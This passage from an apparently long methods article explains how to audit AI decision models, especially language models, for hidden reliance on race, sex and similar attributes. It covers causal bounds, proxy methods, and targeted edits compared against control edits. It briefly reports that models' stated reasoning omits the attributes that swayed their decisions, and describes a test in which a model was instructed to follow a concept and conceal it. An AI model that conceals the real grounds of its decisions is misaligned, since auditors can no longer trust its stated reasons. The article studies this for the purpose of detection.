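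These ranges do not shrink as the log grows, but they do shrink if the cues predict race better. For example, if each district were 95% one group, the range for the first row would be 30 to 50 points. Kallus and colleagues prove that the data determine a single value only if almost every combination of cues determines either the person's race or the decision. Otherwise, the auditor needs a further assumption. One option is to assume that race and the decision are unrelated among people with the same cues, which leads to the weighted estimate. But this assumes that the model uses no signal of race beyond those cues, which is often what the audit is supposed to find out.

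They calculated bounds for 14,903 mortgage applications from white, Black and Asian or Pacific Islander applicants with incomes up to $100,000, using county, income or both as cues to race. All of the bounds contained the true gap, but they were "fairly wide", and none excluded zero. Adding income to county barely narrowed them. Assuming that the link between race and approval changes only gradually with income helped somewhat. The income-only bounds then indicated that white applicants' approval rate was higher than or about the same as Black applicants', but the size of any gap remained very uncertain. They concluded that it was "nearly *impossible*" to draw reliable conclusions about disparities from these data. Surnames might have narrowed the bounds, but the researchers had none.

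The method was more informative for an algorithm that recommends high or low doses of warfarin, a blood thinner, because the cues included genetic variants that predict both race and the right dose. Among patients who needed a high dose, the bounds showed that the algorithm was less likely to recommend one to Asian patients than to others. It still wasn't clear whether white or Black patients did better.

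All of these bounds are for differences in outcomes, not for reliance.

### Two imperfect measures of the attribute

With two measures of A that have different errors, an auditor can sometimes recover the exact gap without knowing anyone's A. Zhou and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2026), in *Causal Inference with a Hidden Treatment*, develop this method for an exposure with two values. The first measure, the surrogate S, is a real attempt to measure A. The second proxy, T, only has to be associated with A. If A were whether people wore masks, S could be their own reports and T their purchases of masks. The method has three main conditions, which must hold among people with the same recorded characteristics:

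- S, T and D are each associated with A;
- among people with the same A, S, T and D are unrelated to one another;
- S is better than a guess, for example because its false-positive and false-negative rates add up to less than 100%.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20% of applicants belong to a religious minority and that the employer removes surnames before the model reads the files. S is whether the surname is typical of the minority, which is true of 80% of members and 10% of other applicants. T is whether the applicant asked to reschedule a skills test that fell on one of the minority's holidays, as 60% of members and 10% of others did. The model recommends 30% of members and 50% of others. The auditor doesn't know any of these figures, only the ones in this table:

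| Asked to reschedule, T | Share of applicants | Recommended, D | Typical surname, S | Recommended and typical surname |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 20% | 38% | 52% | 16.4% |
| No | 80% | 48% | 17% | 6.9% |

Comparing applicants by surname alone gives a gap of 12 points instead of 20, because some people are in the wrong group. To correct this, the auditor has seven independent numbers (the two shares in the first column add up to 100%) and seven unknowns, which are the size of the minority and the rates of S, T and D in each group. The solution comes from this calculation:

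```
[ 0.164  0.069 ]   [ 0.38  0.48 ] ⁻¹     [ −0.425  0.525 ]
[ 0.356  0.101 ]   [ 0.62  0.52 ]     =  [ −1.225  1.325 ]
```

The columns of the first two matrices are for applicants who did and did not ask to reschedule. The first matrix contains the shares who have a typical surname and whom the model did or did not recommend. The second contains the shares whom the model did or did not recommend, regardless of surname. An eigenvector of the resulting matrix is a pair of numbers that the matrix only rescales, and the eigenvalue is the scale factor. Under the independence condition, the eigenvalues are the shares of each group with a typical surname, 0.8 and 0.1. The eigenvectors, scaled to add up to one, are (0.3, 0.7) and (0.5, 0.5), so the model recommends 30% of one group and 50% of the other. The calculation alone does not identify the minority, but the third condition requires typical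 surnames to be more common in the minority, so it is the group with the 0.8 share.

If the model recommended both groups equally often, the second matrix would have no inverse. The auditor can check for this first, because decisions would then be unrelated to both S and T.

The method recovers the missing attribute, not the missing qualifications, so portfolios could still account for some or all of the 20-point gap.

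A language model that reads the whole file is likely to break the independence condition. Suppose the employer leaves the surnames in, and the model recommends 30% of applicants with a typical surname and 50% of the rest, regardless of religion. The true gap between the religious groups is 14 points, but the calculation gives 20. It also gives eigenvalues of 1 and 0, as if surnames identified religion perfectly, because it has separated people by surname instead of religion. An auditor might notice those eigenvalues, but if the model lowers the recommendation rate by 10 points for the surname and 10 for other signs of membership, they are a plausible 0.89 and 0.05, and the estimated gap is 20 points instead of 17.

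Removing surnames may not be enough. Devout applicants may be more likely both to ask for another test date and to mention their congregation in a cover letter, so T and D would be related even among members. The same problem may affect Zhou and Tchetgen Tchetgen's estimate of the effect of Alzheimer's disease on the size of the hippocampus. Their two measures of the disease are the recall and orientation scores from one cognitive test, and a bad day could lower both.

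### Hidden mediators

Sometimes the auditor knows A but cannot observe a mediator, M, through which A affects the decision, D. In *Causal Inference with Hidden Mediators*, Ghassami, Yang and colleagues (2021) show how to separate the effect of A through M from the rest of its effect. The part through M, called the natural indirect effect, is the average change in D when M changes to the value it would have had under the other value of A, while A otherwise stays the same.

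The auditor needs two imperfect measurements of M. The first must be unrelated to A and to the second measurement among people with the same M. The second must be unrelated to D among people with the same M and A. No hidden variable can affect both M and D. The measurements must also capture all the variation in M, which is the completeness condition again.

For example, the screener that rewards portfolios recommends 40% of men and 32% of women. Portfolios are now the mediator, and the two measurements are the exam, W, and the second test, Z. The auditor fits the same bridge function, 65% for applicants who pass the exam and 15% for those who fail, but averages it over women's exam results alone. Since 34% of women pass, the average is 0.34 × 65 + 0.66 × 15 = 32%. This is the share of men the screener would recommend if they had women's portfolios, so the whole eight-point gap passes through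 portfolios.

To study reliance, the auditor would instead let M be how strongly the file signals the applicant's sex. Two reviewers might read different parts of each file and rate how likely the applicant is to be a woman. The natural indirect effect would then be the average change in the decision if women's files carried the signals typical of men's, or the reverse. But some signals of sex, such as forklift experience, are also qualifications, so qualifications affect both M and D, which breaks one of the conditions. If one reviewer responds to hobbies and the other to wording, the two ratings also don't measure the same M.

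Even if every condition holds, the method identifies only an average indirect effect. It cannot show that the effect runs through a particular proxy cue, because M is whatever the two measurements share, which could be a mixture of names, hobbies and phrasing. Opposite effects can also cancel out, for example if a feminine signal lowers scores for engineering jobs and raises them equally for nursing jobs. By contrast, proxy use as Datta and colleagues define it is a claim about a component inside the model.

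Ghassami and colleagues also extend the front-door method, which can estimate the total effect of A despite hidden confounding between A and D if the entire effect passes through M. The total effect includes the part that comes from real differences in qualifications, so it does not isolate reliance, even though the method seems to suit a model, where A can reach D only through X.

### A recorded cue and recanting witnesses

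If the log contains the suspected cue but not the qualifications, the auditor can treat the cue as M and use two controls, Z and W, for U. *Proximal mediation analysis* (Dukes, Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2023) developed this approach. Its example is a job-training programme that might reduce crime by increasing employment, with motivation as the hidden confounder. The controls must meet stricter conditions than before, because the cue must not affect W, and Z must not affect the cue. For example, if the cue is a degree from a women's college and the college's teaching raises exam marks, the exam is not a valid W.

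The method also relies on a "cross-world" assumption about what the decision would be under one value of A and what the cue would be under the other. Nobody can observe both for the same person, so no experiment can verify it.

Another problem arises if A affects the hidden qualifications. Suppose men have more experience on average, experienced people write more assertively, and the model rewards both experience and an assertive tone. Experience is then a recanting witness, a variable that A affects and that affects both the mediator (tone) and the outcome (the score). The name reflects a contradiction in the natural indirect effect, which gives a woman the tone she would have if she were a man. Her experience would have to change to produce that tone, but stay the same in its direct effect on her score.

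The auditor has to adjust for experience because it confounds the link between tone and score, but adjusting blocks the part of the effect that runs from sex through experience to tone. The auditor therefore cannot identify the natural indirect effect in general, but can identify a narrower effect, which runs from sex to tone to score without passing through experience. Suppose men write 0.5 points more assertively than equally experienced women, men's extra experience adds another 0.4 points, and each point of tone adds one point to the score. The full effect through tone is 0.9 points, and the narrower one is 0.5. The narrower effect is closer to reliance because it leaves qualifications unchanged.

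Wu, Bai and Cui (2026), in *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses*, show how to estimate the narrower effect when the recanting witness is hidden. With the exam and the second test as controls for experience, one version has three steps:

1. Among women, fit a bridge function of the exam mark and the tone that matches their average scores at each value of Z and tone.
2. Among men, fit a second bridge function, of the exam mark alone, that matches the average of the first at each value of Z.
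3. Average the second function over women's exam marks.

The result is the average score women would get if they kept their own experience but wrote in the tone of men with the same experience. Subtracting women's actual average gives the effect.

The exam must not reflect tone, so a multiple-choice exam would be safer than an essay. The method also needs the cross-world assumption and assumes that tone and score share no other hidden cause. This last condition is doubtful when a language model does the scoring, because an assertive applicant may also choose different verbs, list different hobbies and describe jobs at greater length. If the model responds to any of these, the estimate may wrongly attribute their effect to tone. If the auditor can rerun the model, they could rewrite the tone of each file without changing the experience it describes.

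## Editing a language model's inputs and comparing with harmless edits

An auditor who can rerun a model can avoid the problem of hidden qualifications by submitting the same applicant's file once as a man's and once as a woman's, then comparing the two decisions. Changing the file in this way is a targeted edit, a change to an input that is meant to alter only the signal of the forbidden attribute.

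Language models change their answers even after edits that should make no difference. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, tested this on 919 medical exam questions about diagnosing a patient, leaving out any in which the patient's sex matters clinically. When they swapped every gendered word, a DeepSeek-R1 model with 8 billion parameters changed 14.9% of its answers. When they had another model reword one sentence in each question, changing about as much text, the DeepSeek model changed 14.1% of its answers. The difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.27), although the 14.9% alone would have looked like evidence of bias.

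The rewording is a control edit, which changes the same input by a similar amount but should not alter the decision. In a larger model with 70 billion parameters, the gender swap changed 7.4% of answers and the rewording changed 6.0%. This difference is small but less likely to be due to chance (p = 0.04).

### Why an edit changes more than the attribute

A new name can suggest a different social class as well as a different race, as critics of the callback experiment with names such as Emily and Lakisha pointed out. It also changes the name's length and perhaps the age the model associates with it. Epidemiologists call this a compound treatment, an intervention that combines the cause of interest with other possible causes. Yang and colleagues argue that every edit to a prompt is compound, because an attribute has to be expressed in particular words, and the model may respond to those words.

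Using many names reduces the effect of any one name's quirks. Keita and colleagues used at least 670 full names for each group and put none of them on more than 12 résumés. But averaging does not remove traits that most of a group's names share. For example, Japanese women's names tend to be shorter than men's, so Hoffstedde and colleagues adjusted for name length in their analysis.

If an edit has several parts, the auditor can separate their effects by testing every combination. Keita and colleagues' male and female résumés differed in the header (name, title and pronouns) and in descriptions such as "technical lead" and "people manager". They made four versions of each of 300 résumés, pairing each header with each set of descriptions. The header's effect is averaged across the two sets of descriptions, and the descriptions' effect is averaged across the two headers, so the two effects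 add up exactly to the original gap in estimated salaries. Where the header had a detectable effect, it accounted for about a third to three fifths of the gap. The rest came from the descriptions, but a technical lead and a people manager do different work, so some of the descriptions' effect may reflect apparent qualifications.

Deleting a cue is also an edit that changes more than one thing. When Hoffstedde and colleagues replaced candidates' names with a privacy placeholder, GPT-4o refused 42% of the requests.

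### The procedure

1. Choose the cue, the control edits and the smallest shift that would matter before running anything.
2. Make the targeted edit in both directions, turning men's files into women's and women's into men's.
3. Make control edits to the same files, matching the length of the targeted edit and, if possible, its position.
4. Run the unchanged files several times.
5. Use the same instructions, settings and provider for every version. If the model gives scores or probabilities, record them as well as the final decision.
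6. For each file, compare the shifts from the targeted edit and the control edit, first in size and then in direction.
7. Include a positive control, which is an edit that should certainly change the answer, to check that the test can detect an effect.

For step 6, let x be the original file, x′ the file after the targeted edit and x″ the file after the control edit. The two comparisons are

- size: the average of |D(x′) − D(x)| minus the average of |D(x″) − D(x)|;
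- direction: the average of D(x′) − D(x) minus the average of D(x″) − D(x).

To find the direction of the effect, the auditor reverses the sign of both shifts when the targeted edit turns a woman's file into a man's. A positive result then always means the model favours women.

The harmless edits should be about as long as the targeted edit, because longer edits change more answers. Yang and colleagues asked a Llama model whether patients could manage their condition at home. Paraphrases that changed 5% of the tokens (the words and parts of words that a model reads) flipped 6% of the answers, while paraphrases that changed 60% flipped 14%. Comparison with a long paraphrase would therefore understate the effect of a short name swap, and comparison with a short paraphrase would overstate the effect of a long targeted edit.

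The repeated runs in step 4 are necessary even at a temperature of zero, which should remove randomness. After Hoffstedde and colleagues redacted the names, the male and female versions of each prompt were identical, but the models still scored the two versions differently in about 17% of the pairs.

Each kind of control rules out a different explanation.

| Control | What it accounts for | What could still explain a larger shift from the targeted edit |
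|---|---|---|
| The same prompt again | Random variation between runs | Sensitivity to any change in wording |
| An irrelevant sentence added to the prompt | Sensitivity to added text | The length and position of the targeted edit |
| A paraphrase of matched length | Sensitivity to wording | Other things the cue suggests, such as class |
| An unrelated word in the same position | Sensitivity to any word added there | Other things the cue suggests |
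| Another name from the same group | Sensitivity to any change of name | Other differences between the groups' names |

### What survived the comparison

Yang and colleagues used this approach to recheck MedPerturb, a study that had concluded that changes to a patient's gender and style of writing influenced models' medical advice. The data consist of 100 patient descriptions and three yes-or-no questions about each patient's care. The four types of edit were swapping the gendered words, removing them, adding uncertain phrases such as "maybe", and adding colourful language such as exclamations. With two Llama models and five measures of change, this gave 120 tests against matched paraphrases. After correction for the number of tests, none of the gender edits had a significant effect. The only five significant results were for colourful language in the smaller model.

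Repeating the prompts would not have been a sufficient control. In 14 of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model, the edit changed the answers more than rerunning the same prompt did, but in 12 of those 14 it had no detectable effect beyond that of a paraphrase. Yang and colleagues caution that the two tests use different statistics, which may account for some of the drop from 14 to 2.

The first check, for whether the method was too strict, swapped the gendered words and asked "Is this patient male?" The two models changed 87% and 96% of their answers, far more than after a paraphrase. The second check, for false alarms, made each patient one year older and asked the same question. In the smaller model, only one of the five measures was significant, and only just (p = 0.046). The larger model showed little effect. These checks show that the method can detect a very large effect and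 rarely reacts to a trivial one. They provide less evidence about whether it can detect a moderate bias with only 100 cases.

Some of the measures had little chance of detecting an effect. The smaller model answered yes to one of the three questions for 99 of the 100 patients, so the flip rate on that question could hardly have shown a small effect. In simulations, measures based on the model's probabilities were much more sensitive than flip rates. Many commercial models do not provide those probabilities, so an auditor may have to ask for a numerical score or run each prompt many times.

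The paraphrases are also imperfect. One changed a "somewhat intense ache" to a "fairly intense ache", which a doctor might read as slightly more severe. If a paraphrase alters the meaning, the model may be right to change its answer, and that change adds to the control shift. This makes the test conservative, because the targeted edit has to exceed a larger shift. Yang and colleagues therefore say that a null result means the targeted edit's effect is indistinguishable from that of the paraphrases, not that it is absent.

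### The direction of the change

Flip rates can hide a serious bias. In a made-up example, a model decides 1,000 loan applications, and an auditor tries two edits on each.

| Edit | Approval becomes refusal | Refusal becomes approval | Decisions flipped | Change in approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 70 | 70 | 14% | None |
| Typically white name replaced by a typically Black name | 120 | 20 | 14% | −10 points |

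A comparison of flip rates finds no difference, but the name swap causes 120 applicants to lose their loans and 20 to gain them, a net loss of 100. If flips were equally likely in either direction, a split this uneven would almost never happen.

The medical exam result has this weakness. An auditor cannot tell from flip rates of 14.9% and 14.1% whether, for example, the gender swap led to less serious diagnoses for women. To find out, the auditor would have to rank the possible answers by seriousness before comparing them.

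Testing whether an edit shifts scores in a particular direction also takes fewer cases than testing the size of the shifts. Suppose any edit moves the model's score up or down at random, with a standard deviation of 1 point, and a targeted edit also lowers every score by 0.3 points. The average squared shift is then 1.09 for the targeted edit and 1 for the control edit, and detecting that difference takes more than 2,000 cases. The average shifts are −0.3 and 0, and about 90 cases are enough to detect that difference.

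One of Yang and colleagues' null results is less reassuring than it looks, because the measures behind it can't tell a favourable change from an unfavourable one. Yang and colleagues took 70 scenarios from DiscrimEval, in which a model decides matters such as loans, and changed the person from a white 60-year-old man to someone of another race, gender or age, which made 14 contrasts. In the larger Llama model, describing the person as Black raised the log-odds of a favourable decision by 1.00 on average, enough to turn a 50% chance into a 73% chance. Yet none of the 14 contrasts could be distinguished from the effects of paraphrasing. The paraphrases may have caused shifts just as large that mostly cancelled out, in which case the model did favour Black applicants. Yang and colleagues did not test direction because they considered that test less suited to contrasts with a single reference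 profile.

They tested the direction of the effect on Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies. They gave two Qwen models 4,472 biographies of professors and nurses and asked for each person's profession. In the larger model, swapping the gender changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrasing did. But changing a man's biography to a woman's lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5, far more than chance would explain. If the model was evenly split on a biography, that would lower the probability of "professor" from 50% to 38%. Few answers changed because the models were nearly certain about most biographies. A shift in log-odds could still change the order of candidates if a hiring model ranked them by score.

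A directional test also needs control edits, because paraphrases can shift a model's outputs in one direction. Yang and colleagues repeated a study of pain treatment with GPT-2 Large, an old model, and found significant differences in 5 of 28 comparisons between racial and gender groups. Paraphrasing significantly changed the average probability of refusing treatment in 18 of 28 comparisons. It had a significant effect in four of the five comparisons where groups differed, which the researchers took as a reason to doubt that race was the cause. Their doubt is reasonable, but two significant effects can differ in size or direction, so it would be better to test the difference between them.

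The test should check for bias in either direction, because a newer model may be biased in the opposite direction from an older one. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested 14 models on 24,024 pairs of applications each and found that the direction of racial bias reversed between earlier and later models.

### Two models with similar flip rates

Young and Matthews (2026), in *EQUITRIAGE*, found a real case like the loan example in emergency medicine. They took patient records from a Boston hospital, added invented first names, and asked five models to rate each patient's urgency from 1 (most urgent) to 5. For 9,346 patients, they made a second version with the sex changed and a new name typical of the same race. DeepSeek-V3.1 rated the two versions differently in 12.0% of pairs, and Mistral-Small-3.2 did so in 12.7%. But DeepSeek rated the woman as less urgent 2.15 times as often as the man,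 while Mistral's ratio was 0.92, which is compatible with no preference. For chest pain, DeepSeek rated the woman as less urgent in 91 pairs and the man in 10.

Young and Matthews measured random variation for only one model, Gemini-3-Flash, which changed 2 of 499 ratings when they repeated the prompt. They also removed the name, age and sex from both versions of each pair, which by their description should have left two identical texts, so these pairs give a rough estimate of random variation for the other models. DeepSeek still rated 11.9% of them differently and Mistral 13.5%. Changing the patient's sex therefore caused hardly any more flips than changing nothing. However, DeepSeek's flips did lean in one direction when the sex differed, with a ratio of 2.15 compared with 1.00 for the identical texts.

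They also replaced names within the same sex and race, for example "Keisha" with "Aaliyah". This is a good control for a name swap because it changes the name without changing the implied sex or race. The table gives DeepSeek's results.

| What changed | Ratings changed | Women rated less urgent, relative to men |
|---|---|---|
| Name only, within the same sex and race | 9.9% | 1.02 |
| Sex only, with the same name | 11.0% | 1.57 |
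| Both | 12.0% | 2.15 |

Replacing a name with another from the same group caused nearly as many changes as the full swap, but the changes had no consistent direction. Changing only the stated sex shifted the outputs in a consistent direction, and changing the name to match strengthened the shift, possibly because a mismatch such as "Keisha, 59-year-old male" gives the model a mixed signal.

Gemini's results look different, because changing only the name altered 18.5% of its ratings and changing only the sex altered 19.2%, while changing both altered only 11.7%. Young and Matthews suggest that a name that matches the sex stabilizes the model's judgement. But they ran the single changes through a different provider from the original files, and the number of outputs suggests that they did not rerun the originals there. The switch of provider could explain why the single changes altered more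 ratings, so this comparison is weak evidence about the effect of names.

### An unrelated word in the same position

A same-group name cannot serve as the control when the targeted edit adds a word such as "Black". In *Beyond Single-Attribute Auditing*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) instead used a matched placebo, an unrelated word in the same grammatical position. They gave models a set of choices designed to reveal stereotypes, then added "White", "Black" or the placebo "standing" to the descriptions of the people. The table shows how the F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, changed.

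| Model | "White" | "Black" | "Standing" |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 Chat | +0.065 | +0.174 | −0.020 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 Reasoner | +0.034 | +0.118 | −0.006 |
| GPT-5-mini | +0.016 | +0.201 | −0.036 |
| Qwen3-235B | +0.011 | +0.016 | +0.022 |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.002 | +0.001 | +0.001 |
| Average | +0.025 | +0.102 | −0.008 |

Merely adding a word does not explain the effect of "Black" in the first three models. In the two Qwen models, the racial words had no more effect than "standing", so the average hides a sharp difference between models. Zhang and colleagues tried only one placebo word, "standing", which may be unusual. Testing 20 unrelated words would show how much their effects vary. The experiment measures accuracy at avoiding stereotypes, so a higher score does not mean the model treated Black people more favourably.

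### Cues left in place

A name swap can greatly understate reliance if the file contains other cues to the same attribute. Suppose a model infers the probability that an applicant is Black and lowers the score by 10 points times that probability. With no other cues, one name suggests a probability of 80% and another suggests 20%, so swapping the names changes the score by 6 points.

Now suppose the file also includes a college and a neighbourhood that together multiply the odds that the applicant is Black by 16. The odds become 64 to 1 (98.5%) with the first name and 4 to 1 (80%) with the second. The same name swap now changes the score by only 1.8 points, because the model can still infer from the college and neighbourhood that the applicant is probably Black. If the auditor changed all three cues to equally strong signals that the applicant was white, the score would change by 9.7 points.

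Many ordinary details can act as leftover cues. Tan and colleagues removed different details from résumés without names and found that languages were enough for models to infer ethnicity, while hobbies and activities helped them infer sex. An auditor can look for these cues by training a classifier to predict the forbidden feature from the edited files. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) applies this check to German résumés with names and gendered wording removed. If the classifier succeeds, the auditor can edit the predictive words to test whether the audited model relies on them.

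Karvonen and Marks tested one such cue by adding membership of a college's alumni network to anonymized résumés. Howard and Morehouse, two historically Black institutions, signalled a Black candidate, and Georgetown and Emory signalled a white one. The models favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges. Karvonen and Marks chose colleges of broadly similar standing in the same two cities, but acknowledge that a college can signal prestige and academic focus as well as race. Replacing Georgetown with Emory would be a useful control edit. If that changed decisions as much as replacing Georgetown with Howard, race would be a doubtful explanation.

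The auditor can edit each cue separately and then edit them all together. The separate edits are easier to interpret but may miss most of the reliance. The combined edit comes closer to measuring the total reliance, but it also changes more details that might count as qualifications. Neither approach covers cues that nobody thought to edit, although an automated search may find some of them.

The bias that remains after removing a cue is easy to misread. When Young and Matthews removed the name and sex but kept the age, DeepSeek's ratio was still 1.25, and it fell to 1.00 when they removed the age too. They concluded that age accounted for the remaining bias, alone or in combination with the medical details. But they calculated the 1.25 by comparing each blinded file with the original, which still stated the patient's sex. A model that used sex would show an imbalance in that comparison even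 if age had no effect. The 1.00 came from comparing two identical texts. To test age, they needed to change only the age.

### Instructions to ignore an attribute

To test an instruction such as "disregard the candidate's gender", the auditor should run the same targeted and control edits with and without it. The effect of the instruction on reliance is

(targeted shift − control shift, with the instruction) − (targeted shift − control shift, without it).

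The control edits are needed both with and without the instruction because the instruction could make the model more or less erratic in general. It could also raise or lower every score without changing how much the model relies on the forbidden feature, so comparing average scores is not enough.

Hoffstedde and colleagues used no control edits, but they estimated how much their instruction changed the 0.162-point advantage of female names. The 95% interval for the change runs from −0.068 to 0.021 points, so the data are compatible with anything from a reduction of about 40% to a slight increase, but not with the removal of the advantage. With the instruction, the advantage fell from 0.38 to 0.29 standard deviations of the paired differences in GPT-4o but rose from 0.07 to 0.13 in Llama 3.3.

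Young and Matthews told their five models to consider only clinical severity and not the patient's demographics. The table shows the ratings that changed when the patient's sex changed, without and with this instruction. The last two columns give the percentage of pairs in which the model rated the woman as less urgent minus the percentage in which it rated the man as less urgent. These differences were calculated from Young and Matthews's flip rates and ratios.

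| Model | Ratings changed, without | Ratings changed, with | Balance against women, without | Balance against women, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 11.7% | 1.7 | 0.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 11.3% | 4.4 | 4.1 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 34.3% | −0.5 | 0.8 |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 38.1% | 0.5 | −4.2 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 48.9% | −1.8 | −1.0 |

The instruction reduced Gemini's imbalance and hardly affected DeepSeek's, which was the largest. Young and Matthews conclude that it made Mistral and GPT-4.1-Nano more sensitive to gender. The direction of GPT-4.1-Nano's changes supports this, since they went from almost evenly split to clearly against men. Mistral's changes remained about evenly split, so the instruction may only have made its ratings less stable. Control edits with the instruction in place would have shown whether it did.

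The rest of a prompt can matter as much as an instruction not to discriminate. All of Karvonen and Marks's main experiments included this instruction. With simple prompts, Mistral Small's interview rates for Black and white candidates differed by about 2 percentage points. When the researchers added Meta's name, location and description of its culture, Black candidates had an 11-point advantage. Three leading commercial models of the time also favoured Black candidates, by 6 to 9 points, when the models had to answer yes or no. The gap disappeared when the models had to explain their reasoning first, but returned when the researchers also asked for only the top 10% of candidates.

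The praise for diversity in Meta's description could have caused the gaps, but they were about as large after Karvonen and Marks removed those phrases for the commercial models. The experiments had no matching condition without an anti-discrimination instruction, so they do not show whether the instructions reduced the bias, increased it or had no effect. They also had no control edits, although random sensitivity to wording would be unlikely to favour Black and female candidates so consistently.

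An auditor should therefore test the instruction inside the employer's full prompt, and repeat the test when the employer changes the prompt or the model. Asking the model for reasoning is not a dependable remedy either. It removed the gap in one of Karvonen and Marks's settings, but in four of the five models that Young and Matthews tested, it increased the number of ratings that changed with the patient's sex. Tan and colleagues also found that asking for explanations may amplify bias.

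The auditor also cannot rely on the model's stated reasons to check whether it followed the instruction. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when they changed the candidate's apparent race or sex. The model did not mention either attribute in its written reasoning for any of them.

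## Searching for unknown cues and calibrating the threshold

The edits described so far all start with a cue that somebody suspected, such as a name or a college. But a language model reads the whole file and may respond to a cue the auditor never thought of.

Dialect can reveal race without naming it. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) showed language models, including GPT-4, short texts in African American English or standard American English that did not state anyone's race, and asked about the people who wrote them. The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs, and in hypothetical trials were more likely to convict them and sentence them to death. When the researchers asked about Black people directly, the newer models gave much more favourable descriptions, so a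 test that named the race could have missed the problem. The researchers also tested other dialects, including Appalachian English, and concluded that a general aversion to non-standard English did not explain the results.

An auditor who knows about this study can test for dialect, but needs some kind of search to find cues that nobody has suggested.

### A search in six steps

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated such a search. It requires only the ability to query the audited model, and other language models do most of the work:

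1. Sort the files into ten groups of similar texts and take three files from each group.
2. Ask a capable model to read these 30 files, without seeing any decisions, and propose concepts that might sway a biased reader. For each concept, it writes one instruction for strengthening the concept in a file and one for weakening it.
3. Have a second model apply both instructions to each file. A third model rates up to 100 of the resulting pairs, and the concept survives only if at least 75% of the pairs change little else.
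4. Run the audited model on the original files and drop any concept that it cites as a reason in more than 30% of its answers.
5. Run the audited model on both versions of about 200 files. Drop any concept that it cites in more than 30% of the answers where the two decisions differ.
6. Test whether the differences favour one version, then add more files until the result is clear or the files run out.

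Step 3 removed 42% of the 556 concepts, including 65% of those for hiring. For example, the edits meant to change a school's prestige often replaced a bachelor's degree from Harvard with a two-year degree from a community college. The check missed some flawed edits, including one meant to change only the tone of a loan application that also changed the purpose of the loan. The casual applicant wants the loan for "a nice vacation", while the formal applicant wants it for a holiday with their family.

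Step 6 uses McNemar's test, which ignores the files that get the same decision in both versions. Let n₊ be the number of files that the model approves only in the stronger version, and n₋ the number that it approves only in the weaker one. If the edit has no consistent effect, these should be about equal, and

z = (n₊ − n₋) / √(n₊ + n₋)

will usually lie between −2 and 2. In the earlier loan example, the name swap caused 120 changes one way and 20 the other, which gives a z of 8.5 in size. The paraphrase caused 70 each way, so its z is zero.

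A search that tests 100 harmless concepts at the usual 5% level will raise about five false alarms. To prevent this, the search divides the 5% by the number of concepts (a Bonferroni correction). With 100 concepts, z has to reach about 3.5 instead of 2. Checking the results repeatedly adds more chances for false alarms, so the early checks are stricter. The threshold is 3.5/√t, where t is the share of the files used so far, which gives 7.0 after a quarter and 4.9 after half. The search also abandons a concept if simulations give it less than a 1% chance of reaching the final threshold.

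These stopping rules cut the cost by about a third, to $5,043 for the whole study, or $97 for each bias it reported. They also tend to exaggerate the reported effects, because testing of a concept is more likely to stop early when chance has made its effect look large.

### What the search found

Arcuschin and colleagues tested seven models from 2025: Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1, QwQ-32B, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two sizes of Gemma 3. The models decided whether to interview job candidates, approve loans or admit students. The table gives the differences in approval rates, in percentage points, for biases that the models' reasoning mostly did not mention.

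| Task | Files | In favour of women | In favour of ethnic or religious minorities | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews | 1,336 | 2.8 to 5.1 (five models) | 2.7 to 5.1 (five models) | Fluent Spanish: 4.0 (one model) |
| Loans | 2,500 | 1.5 to 2.8 (five models) | 2.0 to 6.0 (two models) | Good English: 2.1 to 4.8 (three models); formal tone: 3.3 to 4.4 (two models) |
| University places | 1,500 | 2.6 to 6.0 (three models) | 2.6 to 5.8 (four models) | None |

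None of the reported biases favoured men or the ethnic majority. Arcuschin and colleagues suggest that training against discrimination may have overcorrected, but say they have no direct evidence for this. The study reports 52 biases, but this count overstates the independent evidence. Six of the hiring concepts, for example, were different ways of changing a candidate's gender.

To check that the search could find a hidden bias, the study instructed one of the Gemma models to decide according to a particular concept and conceal it. The search found 34 of 40 such biases and got the direction right every time. This is a useful positive control, but it provides little evidence about effects of three points, because the instructions were to "always" approve or reject. The study did not run a matching set of harmless edits to measure how often the search gives false alarms.

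The paper lists other limits. The search can find only concepts that the proposing model generates, and it misses many small effects. The hiring task covered only one software job, so the preference for women might differ for nurses or executives. The edits may change more than the intended concept, and some of the concepts may be legitimate grounds for a decision.

Fluency in Spanish, for example, is a skill as well as a possible cue to ethnicity. In a follow-up with four models and 200 files each, adding fluent Spanish raised interview rates by 3.5 to 5.0 points. French changed them by −0.5 to 2.0 points and German by −2.5 to 1.0. Mandarin had an effect of 5.5 points in one model and little effect in the others. Arcuschin and colleagues think this pattern is evidence that the models respond to ethnicity, since a general preference for languages should have raised the rates for French and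 German too. But Spanish may simply be more useful than French or German to employers in the United States. None of these effects was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, and the follow-up left out QwQ-32B, the only model in which the search had found the bias.

To weaken the concept of good English, the editing model filled loan applications with grammatical errors, and three models then approved fewer of them. This does not show that the models penalize African American English, because a dialect has its own consistent grammar. An auditor could test for that penalty by writing each application in standard English, in the dialect, and in standard English with a similar number of random errors. If the dialect lowered approvals more than the errors did, a general penalty for non-standard writing would be a poor explanation.

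### What a model's silence shows

Arcuschin and colleagues were looking for biases that a model's reasoning does not mention, so they dropped concepts that the model cites. An auditor looking for reliance should keep those concepts. A model that refuses loans because of applicants' religion relies on religion whether or not its reasoning mentions it.

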